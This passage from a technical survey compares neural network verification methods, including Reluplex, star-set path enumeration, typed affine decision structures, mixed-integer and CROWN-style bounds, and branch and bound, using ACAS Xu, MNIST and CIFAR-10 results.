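z1 = x,   h1 = ReLU(z1)
z2 = -x,  h2 = ReLU(z2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The value of y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the last equation true, it also raises h1 to 0.5.
2. Now h1 is 0.5 but z1 is still 0, which violates the first ReLU. Reluplex raises z1 to 0.5.
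3. The equations then require x = 0.5 and z2 = −0.5. Since h2 is still 0, both ReLUs are correct, and x = 0.5 answers the question.

The search never had to choose a phase for either neuron. Reluplex splits a ReLU into an on case and an off case only after five repairs have failed to last. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and once the range of z excludes zero, that neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined the phases of all the others. When the ranges contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the contradiction and undoes every split made after it.

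The table gives the results for all ten properties. Times and splits are totals over the networks for which the search finished.

| Property | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 h | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23.0 h | 372,903 |
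| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | holds for 42 | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | holds for 42 | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | holds for 1 | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 50.1 h | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | – | – |
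| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | fails for 1 | 11.1 h | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | holds for 1 | 27.7 h | 227,002 |
| 10. Faraway intruder: "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

The failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The failure of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also found it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues concede that Reluplex does not guarantee correct verdicts, since it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and only monitors the rounding errors.

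### Star sets: one set of inputs per path

Star-set enumeration is closer to symbolic execution because it follows every feasible path to the end. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for neural networks. The method passes a set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set in two wherever a neuron's pre-activation can be either positive or negative.

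A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G and a list P of linear inequalities. It contains all points of the form c + Ga, where the vector a satisfies P. At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P describes the permitted inputs, so a is simply the input. An affine layer changes c and G but leaves P alone. In the earlier three-neuron network, whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first two pre-activations form the star

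```
(z1, z2) = (-1, 0) + a1*(1, 1) + a2*(1, -1)
P: 0 <= a1 <= 1,  0 <= a2 <= 1
```

To decide whether h1 can be both on and off, two linear programs find the smallest and largest values of z1, which are −1 and 1. The range includes zero, so the algorithm makes two stars:

```
h1 on:   (h1, z2) = (-1, 0) + a1*(1, 1) + a2*(1, -1)
         P and a1 + a2 >= 1

h1 off:  (h1, z2) = (0, 0) + a1*(0, 1) + a2*(0, -1)
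         P and a1 + a2 <= 1
```

The new inequality is the branch condition from symbolic execution, and P is the path condition. Continuing through h2 and h3 gives five stars, one for each feasible pattern. If a star contains an unsafe output, P shows exactly which inputs produce it.

Ordinary polytopes, described by their flat sides, can represent the same sets, but passing them through an affine layer is slow. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact analysis of ACAS Xu was over 70 times faster with star sets than with polytopes. It also reports that a later method based on face lattices was faster still.

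In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared an improved version of the star method, which follows every feasible path, with other tools on all 45 networks. The star method took 1,371 seconds in total for property 3 and 470 for property 4, while Reluplex took 28,454 and 11,880. *ReluVal* was faster than both, taking 416 and 27 seconds. It computes bounds on the outputs and subdivides the input set where the bounds are too loose, instead of following every path.

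Each of these two properties failed on three networks. Katz and colleagues had already proved both properties for the other 42, so these must be the three networks they left out.

### Making each path cheaper

Bak and colleagues sped up the star method without reducing the number of paths. Their improvements are part of a tool called nnenum.

- **Search order.** Tran and colleagues had originally processed all the stars layer by layer. Following one path to the end before starting the next finds violations sooner, so the search can stop early. When a property holds, the order makes little difference.
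- **A known point.** Each star carries one concrete point. If its pre-activation is positive, the on branch is certainly feasible, and a single linear program can check the other branch. Concolic tools save work in the same way.
- **An enclosing zonotope.** A zonotope is a star whose list P contains only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Finding its smallest and largest values takes a simple sum instead of a linear program. nnenum keeps a zonotope around each star and calls the solver only if the zonotope's range includes zero.
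- **Early bounds.** nnenum checks all neurons in a layer before splitting any of them. If a neuron cannot change phase anywhere in a star, it needs no further check in the pieces. This gave a slight improvement.
- **Shrinking the zonotope.** After each split, nnenum uses the new inequality to tighten the zonotope's bounds. Using linear programs to find the tightest possible bounds took more time than it saved.

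Bak and colleagues tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 180 problems, on a laptop with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer search | about 90 |
| One path at a time | about 120 |
| With known points and zonotopes | about 145 |
| All improvements, 12 parallel threads | 180 |

Some of the final gain comes from running 12 threads, but implementation also matters a great deal. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports a separate experiment with exact star sets that could not finish checking property 2 within 48 hours for three networks. The method computed all possible outputs before looking for a violation, so it could not stop early.

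Full enumeration does unnecessary work when a property is easy to prove. Property 1 allows scores up to 1,500, but on one network the score is always below 1. A rough bound is enough to prove the property at once, yet nnenum still visits every path. *Neurify*, a faster successor to ReluVal, was clearly the fastest on property 1, but nnenum was generally faster on properties 2 to 4 when a problem took more than about two seconds. An approximate version of the star method, which never splits and relies on rough bounds alone, proved only 68 of the 180 problems, and nnenum solved all 68 quickly too.

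### How many paths the search visits

On property 9, NNV and nnenum both visited 338,600 paths, but nnenum was about 150 times faster. The search had to visit only about one in 6 × 10^84 of the 2^300 conceivable patterns. A program with 18 or 19 independent if-statements has about as many paths as the search visited.

Reluplex split 227,002 times on the same problem, so its search ended in at most 227,003 branches, about two-thirds of the number of paths. Delaying the splits therefore avoided surprisingly few cases.

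Property 7 is much harder because it covers the entire input space. Reluplex failed to finish it, and nnenum visited hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. The total number of feasible paths is unknown, but the number visited is compatible with the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^10 from Hanin and Rolnick's formula. Property 9 covers only about 3 × 10^-8 of the same space by volume but has 338,600 paths, so a small set of inputs can still contain many regions.

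Having only five inputs limits the number of regions. It also keeps the linear programs small, because a star describes every layer in terms of those five inputs, however wide the layer is.

Running time still rises steeply with the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to the network's inputs could alter its advice. For one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds when each input could change by at most 0.01, but 14,560 seconds when the limit was 0.1.

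### The same search on images

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) tests complete enumeration of activation regions on both ACAS Xu and MNIST. The search starts in the activation region of one input and reverses one inequality at a time. A linear program checks whether a region exists on the other side, and the search adds any new region to a queue. For deeper networks, it explores the regions of each layer inside those of the previous layer. Before starting, it discards every border that does not cross the permitted input set.

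On ACAS Xu, checking the first region was enough to find a violation in every network that violates property 3 or 4. For property 2, checking about 10,000 regions was enough for most of the violating networks.

The MNIST network has 784 inputs and two hidden layers with 40 and 20 ReLUs. Xu and colleagues took 50 test images and looked for changes that would alter the label. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, they found such changes for 11 images. With a limit of 0.05, many images had an adversarial example in their own activation region, where DeepCheck would have looked. For others, the search visited more than 10,000 regions before finding an adversarial example. Proving that none exists would require searching every region within the limit.

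Bak and colleagues also ran nnenum on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the permitted change was small enough, but they conclude that path enumeration is "the wrong approach" for such networks because the number of paths quickly becomes too large. With many inputs, neurons can change phase more independently, so more if-statements fork on each path.

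nnenum itself has since moved away from pure enumeration. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a version that combines splitting with over-approximations, which cover both phases of a neuron at once, and that entered several image benchmarks. Two years later, it also entered a benchmark based on the large classifier VGG16, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

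### Checking that two networks agree

Path enumeration can also compare two networks, such as a network and its compressed version. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) considers two kinds of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for every permitted input, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving a safety property of a single network.

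Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It runs the input set through the first network until it has a star for one complete path.
2. It takes the path condition of that star and runs only the inputs that satisfy it through the second network, which may split them further.
3. For each resulting star, both networks are affine in the same variables. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the difference between their outputs, and linear programs find its largest size.

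If the difference is below ε on every pair of paths, the networks are ε-equivalent. Joining the two networks into one would also work but would create much larger weight matrices. Katz and colleagues had tried to prove that small input changes have small effects everywhere by putting two copies of a network side by side in Reluplex, but succeeded only on small networks.

Two almost identical networks can be hard to compare. For example, if one computes ReLU(x − 0.5) and the other ReLU(x − 0.501), for x between 0 and 1, their outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but there are three cases to check: both neurons are off up to 0.5, only the first is on between 0.5 and 0.501, and both are on after that. In a large network, thousands of these narrow regions can multiply the work, and rounding errors may cause a solver to wrongly classify their paths as infeasible. Teuber and colleagues therefore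 use an exact solver to confirm every path that appears infeasible.

The first version of the algorithm took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on nine test problems. Teuber and colleagues then added faster bounds and over-approximations. The improved version outperformed *MILPEquiv*, a method based on mixed-integer programming, on four of five ε-equivalence problems involving ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. For networks that differ only in the rounding of their weights, they still recommend *ReluDiff* and its successor *NeuroDiff*, which propagate bounds through two networks with similar weights.

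## Typed affine decision structures: all paths in one decision diagram

In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) execute the whole network symbolically and store all its paths in a typed affine decision structure (TADS), which resembles a decision tree. A star-set tool, by contrast, can discard each path after checking it. Each inner node of a TADS tests an affine inequality in the inputs, and each leaf holds an affine function. The tests lead each input to a leaf, whose function gives exactly the network's output. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which determines which structures one can add or chain together.

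Once the diagram exists, many questions about the network can be answered with simple operations on it. But the diagram can be exponentially larger than the network.

### Building the diagram

For every unfinished path, the construction keeps the part of the network still to run, the path condition, and the affine function that leads from the inputs to the current values. It needs only two rules:

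1. If the next step is an affine map, compose it with the function so far.
2. If the next step is a ReLU on one of the values, split the path. The on branch gains the condition that this value is at least zero. The off branch gains the opposite condition and sets the value to zero.

In the three-neuron network, h2 goes both to h3 and to the output. The second affine map therefore turns (h1, h2) into (h2, h1 − h2), and the last ReLU acts only on the second value. The path for pattern 110 develops like this:

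| Step | Function of the inputs | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (x1, x2) | – |
| First affine map | (x1 + x2 − 1, x1 − x2) | – |
| h1 on | unchanged | x1 + x2 > 1 |
| h2 on | unchanged | x1 > x2 |
| Second affine map | (x1 − x2, 2·x2 − 1) | – |
| h3 off | (x1 − x2, 0) | x2 ≤ 1/2 |
| Sum | x1 − x2 | – |

The diagram can also be built layer by layer. Each layer has its own small TADS, and attaching a copy of the second TADS under every leaf of the first chains the two together. The leaf's function is then substituted into the tests in its copy so that they refer to the original inputs. The test for h3, h1 − h2 > 0, becomes 2·x2 − 1 > 0 under the leaf where h1 and h2 are both on, and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 under the leaf where only h1 is on.

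Two reductions keep the result smaller. The first removes a node when the earlier tests on every path to it already force the same outcome, and redirects its incoming edges to the only branch that can be taken. Schlüter and colleagues use a constraint solver to find such nodes. The second merges nodes that compute the same function, which turns the tree into a diagram whose branches can rejoin.

### The three-neuron network as a diagram

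Before any reduction, the three-neuron network gives a tree with seven tests and eight leaves. Removing infeasible branches leaves four tests and the five paths found earlier:

```
x1 + x2 > 1 ?
  yes: x1 > x2 ?
         yes: x2 > 1/2 ?
                yes: x1 + x2 - 1
                no:  x1 - x2
         no:  x1 + x2 - 1
  no:  x1 > x2 ?
         yes: x1 - x2
         no:  0
```

The leaves contain only three different functions, so merging equal leaves reduces the diagram to seven nodes, compared with 15 in the full tree. The diagram does not depend on the inputs lying between 0 and 1, so it describes the network on the whole plane.

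The diagram could still be smaller. If x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2, then x2 > 1/2, so the upper half could test x2 > 1/2 immediately and skip x1 > x2. That would leave three tests and four paths. The two reductions don't make this change because neither test is redundant in its current position.

Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that TADS have no unique normal form. Binary decision diagrams, which engineers use to check digital circuits, have one because every path tests the same variables in the same order. In a network, the inequality tested at a later neuron depends on the phases of earlier neurons, so different paths have different tests. Forcing these tests into one order would typically make the diagram's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

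Schlüter and Nolte draw the complete TADS of a slightly larger network, with two inputs and seven ReLUs. The diagram has 13 paths, out of 128 conceivable activation patterns, and ten different leaf functions. Four of the ReLUs form two pairs with exactly opposite pre-activations, which alone rules out most of the patterns.

### Explaining and comparing networks

To explain a single decision, one follows the input down the diagram and reads off the test results and the leaf function. DeepCheck gets the same information by running the network on that input. The diagram is more useful for questions about all inputs at once.

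To compare two networks, one subtracts their diagrams by placing a copy of the second under each leaf of the first and subtracting the leaf functions. The networks are equivalent if every feasible path ends in the constant zero. Otherwise, the feasible paths with other leaves describe exactly where the networks differ and by how much. Teuber and colleagues, who use star sets to compare networks, do the same subtraction for one pair of paths at a time.

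Suppose that a second network has the output h2 + 1.1·h3 instead of h2 + h3. The difference is 0.1·h3, which is 0.1·(2·x2 − 1) under pattern 111, 0.1·(x1 + x2 − 1) under pattern 101, and zero elsewhere. If differences of up to 0.05 are acceptable, one can filter them out with

```
ReLU(t1 - t2 - 0.05) + ReLU(t2 - t1 - 0.05)
```

where t1 and t2 are the two diagrams. The result is positive where x1 > x2 > 3/4, and where x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 3/2. These two triangles cover about 9% of the unit square.

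The time for such a comparison grows at most with the product of the two path counts. This bound is consistent with Teuber and colleagues' proof that the problem is coNP-complete, because each diagram may already have exponentially many paths.

Schlüter and colleagues demonstrate the comparison on a continuous version of XOR (exclusive or). The network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should be close to 1 at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) and close to 0 at the other two. A hand-built network can do this with two ReLUs, since ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) equals |x − y|. The TADS of this solution needs one test and two leaves. Schlüter and colleagues didn't find a solution this simple by training. Their attempts with networks substantially smaller than the one they settled on all failed to get close to the required values.

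They trained this larger network twice with different settings. Both versions solved the task well, and the first was within 0.1 of the correct value at every corner. The diagram of their difference was only about twice as large as the original diagrams, although it could have grown quadratically. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in eight regions, all near the centre of the square, far from the corners where the task defines the correct value.

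These differences don't matter if the networks are used as classifiers. Schlüter and colleagues extended each diagram with a test that returns 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can't compute this function because the function jumps from 0 to 1, but a TADS can. Comparing the two diagrams showed that the classifiers agree near the centre and disagree mostly along the borders between the classes. Testing only the four corners would have shown no disagreement.

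### Executing only part of the network

Schlüter and Nolte write that executing a network exhaustively is "almost always infeasible", so they describe ways to build only part of the diagram. One way is to stop early, which gives a partial TADS, where a leaf may hold the values of a hidden layer and the number of the next instruction in the translated program. An analysis can pick a leaf, run one more instruction and continue wherever the result looks interesting. DeepCheck's search corresponds to a partial TADS with only one path followed to the end. If bounds show that no continuation from a leaf can violate a property, the analysis can skip everything below that leaf.

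Another way is to restrict the inputs before starting, which Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) call precondition projection in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*. They write the permitted region as a small TADS that sends every input outside the region to a leaf marked "undefined", put this TADS in front of the network's diagram, and remove all paths that end at that leaf.

For example, let each input of the three-neuron network change by at most 0.08 from (0.9, 0.2). Then x1 is greater than x2, and x2 is less than 1/2. The sum x1 + x2 can still fall on either side of 1, but both branches lead to x1 − x2, so the diagram shrinks to that one leaf. The smallest value of x1 − x2 in this box is 0.54. If the network labels outputs above 0.5 "high", this minimum proves the label for the entire box, including the part where h1 is off, which DeepCheck would not have covered.

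### Handwritten digits with two and six inputs

Nolte and colleagues use this method to check whether small changes to an MNIST image can alter its label. They add a diagram that finds the highest of the ten scores. No such change alters the label if every feasible path in the restricted diagram ends in the correct class. When all 784 pixels can vary, this works only for quite small networks.

They therefore reduce the number of inputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. They then describe each image by its coordinates along the first few directions. One option is to leave the network unchanged and search only along these directions. This can find adversarial examples but can't prove that there are none, since most changes to an image lie outside the search.

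The other option is to change the network so that it receives only the PCA coordinates. Changing each pixel by at most ε can move a coordinate by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries in its direction. This sum is at most 28 for any direction in a space of 784 pixels, and at most about 20 for the first six directions on MNIST. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.3 in each coordinate therefore also covers changes of up to 0.015 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an adversarial example within those coordinate limits may require pixel changes larger than 0.015.

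Nolte and colleagues built diagrams for networks with five layers of ten neurons, each within 0.3 of one test image.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784, no PCA | 91% | – |

The diagram with 51 nodes showed that the label of one image of a 9 was unstable, because one path led to an almost identical image that the network classified as a 5. Nolte and colleagues describe the diagram with 4,600 nodes as still manageable. The two diagrams belong to different images, so the 90-fold increase is only a rough guide to how much four more inputs enlarge a diagram. For 50 ReLUs, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate rises much faster, from 1,250 regions to about 22 million, but it covers the whole input space instead of a small box.

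A network with 74% accuracy on MNIST is of little practical use. Nolte and colleagues report that accuracy can still reach 90% with about a tenth of the inputs, but that leaves dozens, many more than the six for which they built a diagram. They argue that developers should accept some changes to a network to get a proof, since a network has no value beyond its accuracy. This is reasonable for a new system, but it doesn't help someone who has to check an existing one.

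### When the exact result is worth its size

Böing and colleagues make a similar trade-off by listing a network's feasible paths once and reusing the list for every property. They translate the network into what they call a sequential linear program. This is ordinary branching code, not an optimisation problem, so existing software analysis methods can be applied to it.

Judging by their times for the network with 38 ReLUs, the list saves time over MathSAT from the 24th property onwards, if other properties take about as long as the one they tested. It already saves time over Z3, which took 5.9 days, on the first property. The number of properties needed therefore depends heavily on the alternative, and the dedicated verifiers of the previous section are much faster than either solver.

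Storage is also a problem for a TADS. The earlier estimate for an ACAS Xu network was 2 × 10^10 regions over the whole input space. Each leaf would hold an affine function from five inputs to five outputs, which takes 30 numbers, or 240 bytes in double precision. Unless many leaves merged, they alone would fill almost 5 terabytes, while the networks were meant to replace a 2-gigabyte table. The 338,600 paths that nnenum visited for the inputs covered by property 9 would need only about 80 megabytes. An exact diagram is therefore realistic for a small region that someone wants to examine repeatedly, but not for the complete network.

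Schlüter and colleagues concede that solver-based verifiers currently scale better, but point out that these tools return only a yes or no and perhaps one counterexample, while a TADS describes every violation. They also hope to shrink the diagrams by removing noise left over from training, but note that finding the noise requires the diagram that is too large to build.

Schlüter and Steffen continued this work with Affinitree, a tool they presented in 2024. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) uses such trees to analyse the fairness and robustness of networks, and to draw their exact decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices of the input space. Working on slices avoids most of the explosion in the number of regions. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, even an ACAS Xu network would have only about 45,000 regions on a slice.

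## Merging both phases of a neuron instead of following each

Path enumeration splits the analysis in two at every neuron that can be either on or off, and never merges the two cases. The verifiers that now handle the largest networks cover both phases at once with an approximation, and split a neuron only if the approximation is too loose to determine whether the property being checked holds. Program analysts also merge paths for much the same reason, to limit the number of cases they must analyze.

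### Merging paths in programs

When the branches of an if-statement rejoin, both copies of the symbolic execution are at the same line of code and differ only in the values of some variables. Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, combine such copies into one. A variable that had a different value in each copy now has a conditional expression. After a ReLU, for example, it would be

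```
h = z if z > 0, otherwise 0
```

The three-neuron network then has a single path with three conditional expressions instead of five paths. The constraint solver now has to handle the different cases inside the formula. It can often skip cases that don't affect the answer, but the formulas are longer and harder to solve. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that merging can therefore make symbolic execution slower. Their tool estimates how often later solver calls will involve the variables that differ between the paths, and merges only when merging looks worthwhile. In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (2014), Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues merge whole stretches of simple code and go back to following single paths where the code is hard to summarise, such as at system calls.

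Böing and colleagues gave MathSAT the whole network as one formula, so their test was a merged analysis in this sense. MathSAT was faster than path enumeration for a single property.

Merging can also be approximate. Abstract interpretation, another method of program analysis, replaces the results of both branches with one simple set that contains them all. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines the analysis of a ReLU this way, as the join of a branch for positive z and a branch that sets the output to zero. The set is quick to compute but may include outputs that the network can never produce.

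### One binary variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program can express the exact merger with linear inequalities. Serra and Ramalingam used such a program to count patterns, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used one to verify networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Let a be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities then describe the output h:

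```
h >= 0
h >= z
h <= u*a
h <= z - l*(1 - a)
```

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z, and the first rules out a negative z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be zero, and the second rules out a positive z. The whole network becomes one set of linear inequalities, with one binary variable for each neuron that can change phase.

The binary variables make this problem hard. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program. To see what this does to h, multiply the third inequality by −l and the fourth by u, then add them. The variable a cancels, which leaves

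```
h <= u*(z - l)/(u - l)
```

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this describes a triangle in the (z, h) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two sides are the graph of the ReLU, and the third is the straight line between its endpoints. This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, but it also contains pairs that the ReLU cannot produce. If l = −1 and u = 1, for example, it allows h = 0.5 at z = 0. The area of the triangle is −l·u/2, so tighter bounds on z give a tighter relaxation.

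In the three-neuron network, the true maximum of y = h2 + h3 over the unit square is 1. Interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, finds that h2 and h3 are each at most 1 and concludes that y is at most 2. The triangle relaxation does better. All three pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2:

```
y  = h2 + h3
  <= h2 + (h1 - h2 + 1)/2                    (line for h3)
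   = (h1 + h2 + 1)/2
  <= ((x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 + 1)/2   (lines for h1 and h2)
   = x1/2 + 3/4
  <= 1.25
```

No linear program over the three triangles can give an upper bound on y below 1.25. A bound of 1.25 is enough to prove y ≤ 1.3 without examining any path, but it can't prove y ≤ 1.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Branch and bound splits a problem into cases when the bound is too loose to prove the property, then computes a new bound for each case. It stops working on a case once the bound proves the property for it. Mixed-integer solvers work this way internally, and Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex and several other verifiers fit the same scheme.

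The three possible first splits give these upper bounds on y:

| Neuron split | Bound if it is on | Bound if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| h2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting on the phase of h3 proves y ≤ 1 with two cases, while enumeration needs five paths. If h3 is on, it equals h1 − h2, so h2 cancels and y is h1, which is at most 1. If h3 is off, y is h2, which is also at most 1. The phases of h1 and h2 don't matter in either case.

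Splitting h2 leaves one case unresolved. With h2 on, the relaxation still allows h1 = 0.5 and h3 = 0.25 at the input (1, 0), although both are actually zero there. Since h2 is 1, the bound on y stays at 1.25. A second split, on either h1 or h3, completes the proof with three cases. One unnecessary case adds little work here, but in a large network a useless split can double the work in all the branches below it.

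Verifiers therefore use quick estimates to choose the neuron whose split will probably improve the bound most. If the estimates are poor or the property holds by only a small margin, branch and bound may still have to split nearly every neuron, so its worst case is as bad as that of path enumeration.

### Bounds without a linear-programming solver

A linear program for a large network has variables for every neuron, so solving thousands of these programs takes too long. CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) avoid the solver by doing the calculation above directly. They start from the output and replace each neuron with a straight line, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. If each input has its own lower and upper limit, the sign of its coefficient determines which limit gives the largest output.

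Keeping expressions instead of intervals lets terms cancel. Yang and colleagues give the example of adding x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the sum between −1 and 3, but the expressions add up to 2·x1, which lies between 0 and 2.

An upper bound needs an upper line for each neuron with a positive coefficient and a lower line for each neuron with a negative one. The upper line comes from the triangle, but any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. To bound h1 − h2 from above in the three-neuron network, for example, CROWN computes

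```
h1 - h2 <= (x1 + x2)/2 - α*(x1 - x2)
```

With α = 1, the bound is 1.5, but with α = 0 it is 1, which is the true maximum. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to find good values of α for all neurons together.

Branch and bound adds a complication, because fixing a phase also restricts the inputs. Suppose that h1 is off and we need the largest value of x1 + x2. Over the whole square it is 2, but this case only includes inputs where z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 is at most zero. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·z1 cannot lower the value on those inputs, so

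```
x1 + x2 <= x1 + x2 - β*(x1 + x2 - 1)
```

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 1, the correct maximum. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds one such term for every split neuron when the calculation reaches that neuron's layer, and uses gradients to choose the β values. Once every neuron has a fixed phase, the best β values give the same bound as the linear program for that path. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore a complete verifier, meaning that it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time and exact arithmetic.

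All of these steps are matrix multiplications that use the same weights in every case, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many cases at once. This is much harder with a linear-programming solver. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both methods. According to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude some of the impossible points in the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass the mixed-integer program to a solver, with l and u from α-CROWN.

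A recent addition uses the restrictions in each case to discard some inputs and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. The developers write that this can more than halve the running time when they verify the stability of neural network controllers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### Clause learning in NeuralSAT

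NeuralSAT takes its search method from the solvers for logical formulas. It treats each phase as a true/false variable and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a phase for an undecided neuron.
2. Work out which other phases follow from the choices so far.
3. Use bounds to check whether any remaining input could violate the property.
4. If none can, record a rule (a clause) that excludes the responsible combination of phases, and return to an earlier choice.

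Clause learning can make up for a bad first split. Suppose NeuralSAT is checking whether y can exceed 1 in the three-neuron network, and it first turns on h2 and then h3. Now y equals h1, so it cannot exceed 1. If the analysis shows that the choice for h2 did not affect this result, the new clause is "h3 is off". With h3 off, y equals h2, which cannot exceed 1 either, so the search ends.

Reluplex also undoes irrelevant splits after a contradiction. Rangaya and colleagues look for small contradictions for the same reason. In α,β-CROWN, BICCOS takes combinations of phases that the search has ruled out and turns them into cutting planes for the remaining cases.

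### Stable neurons

A stable neuron has the same phase for every input under analysis, so it never needs a split. In the three-neuron network, no neuron is stable over the whole square. But if each input can change by at most 0.08 from (0.9, 0.2), interval arithmetic gives these limits:

| Neuron | Range of the pre-activation | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | −0.06 to 0.26 | unstable |
| h2 | 0.54 to 0.86 | always on |
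| h3 | −0.86 to −0.28 | always off |

Since h3 is off, y equals h2. These limits therefore give the same minimum of 0.54 as the TADS for this box, without any splits.

Yang and colleagues report that in their experiments, a significant proportion of neurons keep the same phase when the permitted change to the input is small. The proportion depends on the network and the size of the input set. It also depends on the verifier, since loose bounds can fail to show that a neuron is stable. Splitting makes more neurons stable. In the three-neuron network, turning h2 off leaves h3 with the pre-activation h1, which is never negative, so h3 no longer needs a split. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect on ACAS Xu.

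ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, shows how much stability matters by removing it. It rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable but the function stays the same. Ladner and colleagues include their description of the tool, which states that properties of the new network are harder to verify. One can see why from a neuron whose pre-activation z is always between 1 and 3. It always outputs z, and so does the expression

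```
2 + ReLU(z - 2) - ReLU(2 - z)
```

Both new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, their triangle relaxations allow any output from 1.5 to 2.5, while the original neuron gave exactly 2.

Developers can also train a network to have more stable neurons. The product l·u of a neuron's lower and upper bounds is negative exactly when the bounds leave its phase open, so Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a training penalty that pushes this product upwards. They report that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of the speedup from setting many weights to zero.

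Certified training has a similar effect, because it adds bounds on the network's outputs to the training objective. This encourages narrow ranges, which are less likely to include zero. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six image classifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the four CIFAR-10 networks:

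| Largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for larger changes caused fewer timeouts but were much less accurate. Stability may explain only part of the difference in timeouts, since these networks misclassify many of the test images, and those images need no proof.

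### Splitting the input along a slanted line

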